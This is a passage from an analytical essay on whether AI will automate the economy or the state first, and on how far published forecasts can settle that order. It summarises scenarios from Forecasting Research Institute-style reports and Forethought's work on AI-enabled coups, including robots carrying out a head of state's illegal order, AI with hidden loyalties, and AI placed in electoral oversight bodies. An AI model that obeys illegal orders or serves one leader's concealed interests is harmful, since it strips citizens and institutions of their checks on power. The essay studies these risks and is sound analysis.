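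*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions or taxing AI to subsidize human work. It expects these measures to delay disempowerment at most. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that give up the gains from AI may fall behind those that do not. International agreement, which *AI 2040* relies on, would help.

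If the process continued, junior office workers would lose their leverage first. Senior staff and manual workers would keep theirs for a time, and some might gain more. After robots spread, only officials and soldiers could hurt the government by refusing to cooperate, and they might not use that power on everyone else's behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that oil states use their income to keep the loyalty of elites and the military, and a state living on AI taxes could do the same.

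Owners of companies and land might also lose power. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an argument by Beren Millidge that wealth does not preserve power when technology is changing quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument assumes that governments look after people mainly because they gain from it. Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions also shape what governments do and are slow to change, but they think material incentives outweigh these influences in the long run. If they are right but institutions keep their influence for several decades, voters would have that time to secure protections while human officials and soldiers were still needed to carry them out.

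### Replacing soldiers and officials first

One of Drago and Laine's own historical examples, taken from a study of how competition shapes states, suggests that armies can change a society before the economy does. Bronze made good weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and after it spread, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. Rulers needed more people to fight for them, which changed how they divided wealth.

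Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how AI could let someone seize power without winning over soldiers, which anyone attempting a coup has to do today. Established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. If AI-controlled weapons were designed to obey one person, that person could use them without soldiers' support.

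Military robots could be used in a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them. In one of the report's examples, tension with a rival country leads the military to replace soldiers with robots quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. The problem appears only later, when the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

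In a similar scenario for government offices, a popular president has AI installed throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks that its actions are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but AI replaces human staff anyway. Resigning is one of the strongest things officials can do when nobody can replace them, as the social workers in Kungsbacka may have shown. But if AI is ready to take over their work, resigning only speeds up the change.

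Cheap AI could strengthen a leader even before it replaces anyone. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With enough AI to read every tax return and permit application, a leader could enforce minor rules against opponents and ignore the same offenses by supporters. Forethought is especially worried about AI loyal to the leader in bodies meant to check the leader's power, such as electoral commissions.

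This could all happen while most people still had jobs, partly because armies may adopt AI sooner than most employers. Forethought expects military rivalry to push them to do so, because AI could speed up weapons development and make each side more afraid of falling behind. Price could matter too. The report cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once production grows. At $18, a robot that could match a person would be worth buying for dangerous work but would cost more than most of the world's workers.

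The second reason is that soldiers can lose their leverage when machines have replaced only some of them. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Workers' leverage is harder to remove, because those who remain in essential jobs can still stop production. Suppose machines do a fifth of the work in both the army and the economy. The remaining workers could still shut the country down, but the automated fifth of the army might be enough to seize the capital if human units hesitated. So soldiers could lose their leverage over the state before workers did, even if the army and the economy were automated equally fast.

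The argument could fail if the other four-fifths of the army does not hesitate. Soldiers reluctant to shoot at comrades may be much more willing to destroy robots, and robots need fuel, repairs and communications that people still provide.

### What workers could do after a coup

If a leader did seize power this way, workers could still go on strike. Forethought thinks strikes might fail because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI. But this requires machines that are ready to do the strikers' jobs, including the physical ones. In its report, Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots capable of replacing manual workers, though it expects employers to adopt these machines gradually.

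The state-first argument is therefore strongest when machines could already do most work but employers have not yet installed them. If robots could fight but could not yet run a power station or a farm, a general strike could still bring down a ruler with an obedient army. The ruler could threaten the strikers, which might work, although it is difficult to force people to do skilled work well. How long the ruler would have to hold out depends on how fast factories can make more robots, which is one of the least certain parts of *AI 2027*.

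The state isn't automated first in all of Forethought's scenarios either. In one, a company automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work, and builds a huge industrial base of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive uses the robots to take power. The report also says that job losses could make coups more likely by causing turmoil. Like Drago and Laine, it says that a government funded by AI taxes would be less accountable.

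### What could halt a state-first process

Forethought proposes safeguards to keep power divided after the army automates. No one person would command enough AI weapons to stage a coup, several companies would supply the weapons, and the AI would refuse illegal orders. A more tentative proposal would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on citizens at home and let only human soldiers put down uprisings. This would keep soldiers in the role where their refusal matters most. The ban would also be easier to check than a promise that AI will obey the law, since outsiders could see whether armed robots were on the streets.

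A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some leaders would only seize power if an easy opportunity came up, and that safeguards could prevent such opportunities. Leaders may also hold back out of principle, or out of self-interest, because a weapon that obeys the president will obey the next president too. George Washington and most later US presidents chose not to seek a third term. The Senate has also kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. These examples show that restraint is possible, but in both cases breaking the rule would not have given anyone permanent power.

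Armies are also cautious about new weapons. Forethought expects that caution to weaken in a crisis, when the threat from an enemy is immediate and a coup seems a speculative risk. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, which puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, makes this more plausible. But the security practitioners described earlier wanted to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, and some of them influence what the army buys.

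### How rivalry between countries could change the order

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues for the research organization RAND, compares how countries fare in eight scenarios, so it bears on the order of automation only indirectly. RAND's 2025 summary of the report, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describes AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Like the LEAP panel's definition, this leaves out physical work.

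In "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI, and rivals of the United States, especially China, gain from it. In "The New '90s", development is centralized and the United States gains while other countries trail. Combined with Forethought's arguments, the two scenarios give different reasons for the state to automate early. In a new cold war, each army would fear falling behind. With one dominant American project, that fear would be weaker, but a small group of officials or executives could control the only advanced AI, and no rival developer could check it for hidden loyalties.

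In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. Such a halt could preserve whatever leverage people still had. If AI had already replaced many office workers but few soldiers, the government would still need its soldiers.

Drago and Laine think a minor malfunction would change little, while a catastrophe caused by AI acting on its own would lead governments to take lasting control of the technology. A government that owned the AI doing most of a country's work would control both the economy and the state, so a disaster could turn an economy-first process into a state-first one. Drago and Laine want better defenses against AI disasters, such as more secure software and early detection of new diseases, so that governments have less reason to centralize.

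### If high-stakes uses spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity or the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a model's good exam results are weak evidence that anyone can build a useful product from it.

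Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. In safety-critical and other consequential work, they think it will lag decades behind what AI can do, because organizations, institutions and regulators limit how fast AI can spread. This implies that companies will automate low-risk work first, and governments will automate benefit decisions or policing much later. The economy would be automated before the state, as in *The Intelligence Curse*, but people would still be needed, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to be controlling AI.

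If AI can be used safely only while people control it, workers, officials and soldiers would all keep some leverage, because the people controlling it could walk out. They would have more leverage over employers that care about safety. A hospital probably could not run its AI without supervisors, but a careless benefits office might do so for months.

The argument depends on institutions waiting until AI is reliable, which they don't always do, as the faulty automated decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs showed. The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan for AI agents is a direct test of the predicted decades-long lag. If the agents take over important decisions on that schedule, the prediction will look doubtful, at least for countries where one leader can overrule the usual obstacles.

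Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis on the grounds that its capabilities are secret and its dynamics unusual. Their essay is evidence that governments may automate civilian decisions slowly, but it is not evidence against armies being automated early.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that a slow start does not show that AI's effects will stay gradual. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign them first, and AI may be able to do more of that kind of redesign itself. On jobs, however, oliviahelens concedes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

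The reply also argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. If both views were right, the result would be close to the state-first order, with most people still in familiar jobs in 2035 and armies having automated as fast as they could.

### Comparing the orders

| | Economy leads | State leads | High-stakes uses spread slowly |
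|---|---|---|---|
| Who has leverage early on | Senior staff, manual workers, officials, soldiers | Nearly all workers, and the soldiers and officials who remain | Almost everyone |
| Who has leverage later | Officials and soldiers | Workers in essential jobs | People who control AI, including officials and soldiers |
| What could halt the process | Elections, limits on AI, slow progress in robotics | Divided command, AI that refuses illegal orders, a general strike | Nothing needs halting unless institutions start to take more risks |
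| Assumption that carries the argument | Governments look after people mainly because they gain from it | A partly automated army can overcome the rest, and the ruler can outlast a strike | Institutions wait until AI is reliable |

If the economy is automated first, the last people with leverage are soldiers and officials, a fairly small group that a government with large AI revenues could afford to buy off. But they are armed, organized and close to power, and they can see what happens to everyone else. If the state is automated first, the remaining leverage belongs to workers, who are far too numerous to buy off. They are also scattered, and a strike would expose them to automated forces that carry out orders without hesitation.

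If the economy is automated before the state, the change should be easier to see coming. Most countries publish figures on unemployment, wages and tax revenue, and elections give people a way to respond while officials and soldiers can still refuse orders. Facts about an army, such as whose orders its weapons follow, are often secret. If the state is automated first, the process could therefore be well advanced before workers realize that they are the only group left who can resist it. For that reason, this order seems more dangerous, even though it leaves more people with leverage.

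The order matters less if the economy and the state are automated at about the same time, because each process could speed up the other. Unrest over lost jobs would give a government a reason to want more obedient police, and taxes on AI companies would give it the money to pay for them. The government could then ignore protests against further job losses. A gap of twenty years between the two processes would leave time for several elections and new laws, but a gap of two years might be too short for either.

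| Work | Order it implies | Mechanism | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No fixed order, though its account of the economy starts with lost jobs | People lose influence in one area, and others use that loss to weaken them elsewhere | Workers' share of output falls while AI takes a larger part in lawmaking and security |
| Drago and Laine | Office workers, then manual workers, while the state gradually stops needing both | Taxes on AI replace taxes on people, so governments stop investing in them | Firms stop hiring junior staff, and more state revenue comes from companies with few employees |
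| Forethought | The army or government can go first, though one scenario starts with a company | AI that obeys one leader replaces soldiers and officials who could refuse | An army buys autonomous weapons without settling whether the law or the leader comes first |
| Pavel and colleagues | None directly, but rivalry or centralized development could bring state automation forward | Countries race for advantage, or one project gains a dominant lead | A government merges AI projects, or rival armies shorten their testing of AI |
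| Narayanan and Kapoor | Low-risk private work first and high-stakes civilian decisions decades later, with military AI left out | Institutions and regulators slow adoption, and people move into controlling AI | Capable AI waits years for approval, and more job advertisements ask for people to supervise it |

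## How far these forecasts can establish an order

Comparing the published dates does not establish which kind of automation will come first. Even two dates from the same survey leave the order uncertain, and some of the forecast developments have already happened, decades earlier than predicted.

### What two dates leave open

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of machines doing every task (HLMI) within 4 years of 2023 and a 50% chance within 24 years. For machines doing every job (FAOL), the corresponding figures are 14 and 93 years.

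To turn each pair of points into a full curve, suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This is called a lognormal distribution, and it suits a milestone that may arrive soon but could also take centuries. The middle of the bell curve, μ, is the logarithm of the 50% date. The 10% point of any bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations below its middle, which gives the spread, σ:

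HLMI: μ = ln 24 ≈ 3.18 and σ = (ln 24 − ln 4) / 1.2816 ≈ 1.40

FAOL: μ = ln 93 ≈ 4.53 and σ = (ln 93 − ln 14) / 1.2816 ≈ 1.48

FAOL comes first whenever its logarithm is the smaller of the two. The difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve, centered on 4.53 − 3.18 = 1.35. Its spread, s, depends on how closely the two logarithms are correlated (ρ):

s² = σ²(HLMI) + σ²(FAOL) − 2ρ × σ(HLMI) × σ(FAOL)

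P(FAOL first) = Φ(−1.35 / s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two dates are 69 years apart, but the probability that FAOL still comes first depends on how correlated the milestones are. It is about 25% if they are independent (s ≈ 2.03), about 17% with a correlation of 0.5, and about 2% with a correlation of 0.9 (s = 0.65).

If nothing is known about how the milestones are related, the range is wider still. The fitted curves give HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2073 and FAOL a 34% chance, so there is at least a 36% chance that HLMI arrives by then and FAOL does not. The chance that FAOL comes first is therefore at most 64%, and the curves alone are consistent with any figure from about zero to 64%.

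The lognormal fit is only illustrative, because AI Impacts averaged many people's gamma curves. The fitted curve for FAOL reaches 80% in about 2345, about five centuries before Adamczewski's reconstruction does. The disputed meaning of "task" matters more than the choice of curve. If a job is more than its tasks, the chance of FAOL coming first should be zero. If "task" covers whole occupations, HLMI cannot come first.

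The survey cannot provide the correlation, because different people answered the two questions, but it could provide a related figure. Everyone asked about jobs estimated when the same four occupations would be automated, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so anyone could check whether people who expect early robot truck drivers also expect early robot surgeons. That would show how opinions correlate across people, but not whether a particular respondent thinks an early breakthrough in one job would bring the other forward, which the calculation requires.

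### Different people, different definitions

For labor, military and administrative automation, there isn't even a pair of comparable curves. Someone who lined up the dates from earlier sections might produce this:

| Kind of automation | Source | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Gartner | 2028 | At least 80% of governments use AI agents for routine decisions |
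| Military | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 2032 | Even chance of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence |
| Labor | Grace and colleagues | 2047 | Even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply |

The table's apparent order of government first, then the army, then the economy comes from the questions behind the forecasts. Gartner's forecast could come true even if every official were still needed. The security practitioners gave a date for AI in general, which is called "military" only because of where they work.

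The effect of asking different people can be very large. If an analyst used the LEAP experts' conditional date for AGI (2050) as a labor forecast and the security practitioners' date (2032) as a military one, the army would appear to be automated 18 years before the economy, although neither group had compared the two. The problem can be written as a sum:

gap between two forecasts = gap the forecasters expect between the events + difference in outlook between the groups + difference between the definitions

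Only the first term is about order. Asking the same people both questions removes most of the second term, and using one definition removes the third. Dispensability could be used as the definition for jobs, armed forces and government.

### What a conditional question would add

Asking the same people for two dates would still leave the correlation unknown. A conditional question gets around this. A respondent would first say how likely the labor milestone is in each period, and then how likely it is that the army would still need its soldiers if the milestone arrived in that period:

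P(labor first) = sum over periods of P(labor milestone in the period) × P(army still needs soldiers, if so)

With invented answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Labor milestone arrives | Chance | Chance that the army still needs soldiers then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2030s | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| In the 2040s | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| In 2050 or later | 30% | 30% | 9% |

This respondent's six short answers give a 53% chance that labor comes first. None of the surveys described so far contains a probability for the order itself. The middle column also shows the respondent's reasoning. Someone who thinks armies would fall behind if progress were fast will give high numbers for the 2030s, and someone who expects armies to automate first will give low ones.

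Conditional questions have their own weaknesses. If the labor milestone doesn't arrive in the 2030s, nobody can ever score the 80% forecast. People may also find it hard to imagine an economy without workers clearly enough to say what its army would look like. Asking directly which will come first would be simpler, and would at least make respondents commit to an order.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

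Even when a question is well designed, the forecasts depend on the judgment of the people who answer it, and events have now tested some of these forecasts. The clearest test is in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving one by 2050. That was three years later than their 50% date for AI doing every task, which should include solving such a problem.

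Two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were solved in 2026. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement accepts as a solution. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with the company's model Claude. The volunteers behind the proof checker Lean verified it the next day, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's AI has also produced a solution to one of the two parts of a third problem, on Yang–Mills theory. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

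The survey's milestone was stricter than the headline suggests, because AI had to solve the problem "without more input from humans". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI presents its paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. On a strict reading, the milestone could still be ahead. But the survey only required that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. AI would have to do without the remaining human help, and it would be very surprising if that took about 24 more years, until 2050.

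LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts a looser question, whether AI would solve such a problem or "substantially assist" in solving it. The survey ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025. The median expert gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI's solution came about 51 weeks after the survey closed.

However, these experts may still prove right under the question's rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so no result from 2026 can count before late 2028. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved before 2026.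 If it took that long again, a 2026 result would not count until 2033, and the correct answer for 2030 would be "no".

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in that article, found the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If the institute recognizes one of the solutions by 2030, Mayland will score (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the median expert (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it takes longer, he will score 0.16 and the expert 0.04. The speed of a committee could therefore determine which of them looks better at forecasting AI.

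Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also had a requirement of this kind. The median answer from 17 people was December 2035, but the AI had to work independently and the proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Coding tests and the length of tasks

Forecasters have also been too cautious about programming. In late 2025, LEAP panelists predicted the best score any AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems.

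The problem set was tiny, so the result is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. According to a reader's comment on the article, the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were too low, though perhaps by less than the percentages suggest. The institute had found the same kind of error before, when specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

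LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems, also looks too low. According to the LEAP paper by Karger and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the harder fourth tier.

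LEAP's forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete were more accurate in the short run. For the end of 2026, experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel predicted the size of the increase correctly, but according to METR's measurement in May, most of it had happened before the survey closed.

The experts' longer-range forecast looks less reliable. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December would mean doubling about every seven months. The experts then gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. Together, these forecasts imply that progress would become at least four times slower as soon as 2026 ended. Progress might slow that much, for instance if money for AI runs short, but nothing in the panel's medians explains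 such a sharp break. People may simply have answered the two questions separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may not measure some models, so a gap in its measurements would not be a sign of a slowdown.

A related measure, the length of task AI can do without writing out its reasoning, has risen much faster than forecast. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, is already 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model gets nearly everything right on their tests, which makes its limit hard to find. This forecast extended a trend instead of averaging opinions, so the tendency to be too cautious isn't limited to panels of forecasters.

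### Driving, laundry and house wiring

For physical work, by contrast, one forecast has moved later. AI researchers said in 2016 that truck drivers would probably be replaceable by 2027, but in 2023 they put the date at about 2035. The 2023 respondents thought it more likely than not that robots could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee within ten years, and expected them to be able to wire a new house within 17.

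Researchers were too optimistic about more than robots. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, and most of the tasks in these surveys are not physical. Forecasts then changed unevenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Among researchers who supplied years, the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by about six years, while the waits for folding laundry and driving trucks changed by less than one. The wait for publishable mathematical theorems also changed by less than a year, so the researchers had not foreseen which kind of mental work would advance fastest.

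Robotaxis offer a test that will come due soon. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. To get there, the share would have to triple every year until 2027 and then grow by only about 40% a year. Mayland assumed instead that it would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

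0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

The two forecasts for 2030 are close, but the expert's forecast for 2027 is more than three times as high as the other. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he gave more weight to factories, capital and regulators who must approve each city in turn. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. An accident could also set the industry back, and a single year without growth would halve his figure for 2030.

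Cognitive milestones have come earlier than forecast in the best-documented cases, and mathematics by decades. The evidence that physical milestones are late is much weaker. Researchers have pushed back the date for truck drivers, but 2027 has not yet passed, and neither have the newer dates for laundry and wiring. The record does support the conclusion that cognitive work has moved ahead of physical work faster than researchers expected. Mayland mentions a possible reason, Moravec's paradox, which is that AI can excel at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and fail at things they find trivial, such as moving objects.

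Mathematics may also be a special case among cognitive tasks. An AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether its argument is valid, but it has no comparable way to check whether a family deserves an exception to a benefit rule. The most striking successes also attract the most attention, so a list of famous achievements that came earlier than forecast will exaggerate the typical forecasting error. I would not assume that AI will master a caseworker's job 24 years ahead of the forecasts just because its success with fluid equations came that early.

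### How uneven errors reverse an order

If every forecast were wrong by the same factor, the dates would be wrong but the order would still be right. The errors in the 2023 survey were uneven. Respondents expected a robot to be able to wire a house in 2040, ten years before AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in about 3 years instead of 27, roughly a ninth of the forecast wait. If the wait for wiring had shrunk as much, robots would have been wiring houses by the autumn of 2025. There is still no sign of a robot that can do so from a one-sentence description, as the survey required, so the predicted order appears to have been backwards.

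The size of error needed for this is easy to calculate. Suppose that each actual wait is the forecast wait multiplied by an error factor e. The physical task comes last, contrary to the forecast, if:

17 × e(wiring) > 27 × e(mathematics)

e(wiring) / e(mathematics) > 27 / 17 ≈ 1.6

If wiring arrives exactly on schedule in 2040, the ratio will be about 9, far more than was needed to reverse the order.

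The order could also reverse for whole occupations. In 2023 respondents expected truck drivers to become replaceable after about 12 years and AI researchers after 30 to 93 years. Shortening the estimate for AI researchers by a factor of between 2.5 and 8, relative to the one for truck drivers, would be enough to put AI researchers first. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, in which a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027, would also put them first unless truck drivers become replaceable almost immediately.

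Armies and governments employ people for both desk work and physical work, so forecasting errors that differ between the two affect them in a more complicated way. A panel in 2026 might expect armies to be able to do without most soldiers by 2045 and ministries without most officials by 2050. If desk work takes half as long to automate as the panel expects, and its forecast for ground combat is right, officials become dispensable in 2038, seven years before soldiers. A law that reserves decisions for people could push the officials' date back again, however capable the machines are. Police officers would probably follow the soldiers' timetable, and intelligence analysts the officials'. Early progress in automating cognitive work is therefore better evidence of the order in which desk and physical jobs will be automated than of the order for the economy and the state.

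The correlation of 0.9 in the first calculation assumes that the same progress drives both milestones, so that if one comes early the other does too. The automation of mathematics and of house wiring has not progressed together. Where one milestone depends mostly on thinking and the other on robots, a lower correlation is more realistic, and separate dates for the two are then weaker evidence of which will come first.

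### What the job figures can test

Forecasts of job loss have had less time to succeed or fail. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues started from a recent unemployment rate of 4.0% and expected 6% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. US unemployment was also 4.0% in November 2026, while payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

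The figures for office work are weaker. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This fits the Metaculus forecast that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink first. The study also found that the gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Drago and Laine expect automation inside firms to begin with reduced hiring.

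The study calls AI a possible cause of the decline, but this is disputed. The decline began only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized around AI, and the 1.5 million figure depends on how long one assumes the pre-pandemic trend would have continued. Goldman Sachs counts only 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a count of layoffs misses jobs that were never filled. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may so far have created more manual jobs than companies say it has eliminated in offices.

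Call centers show how hard it is, even in one industry, to separate job losses caused by automation from those caused by offshoring. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), and the fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The decline began in rich countries, so some of the jobs lost there may have gone to cheaper workers abroad rather than to machines.

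The figures also can't yet show which forecasters are right, because most of them expected little change in total employment by now. Even in *AI 2027*, unemployment rises by only one percentage point in the year to October 2027, shortly before superintelligence arrives. An unemployment rate of 4.0% is therefore compatible with both the fastest and the slowest scenario.

Hiring of beginners may be a more sensitive test. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023, but about 7% when LEAP asked about them in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay near that level until 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, though some panelists attributed the drop to the wider economy rather than AI. Another of the panel's forecasts comes closer to measuring whether workers are dispensable. The median expert saw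 an even chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Such companies would show that a valuable business can run with hardly any staff of its own, which the unemployment rate cannot show. There is no equivalent forecast for armies or government ministries.
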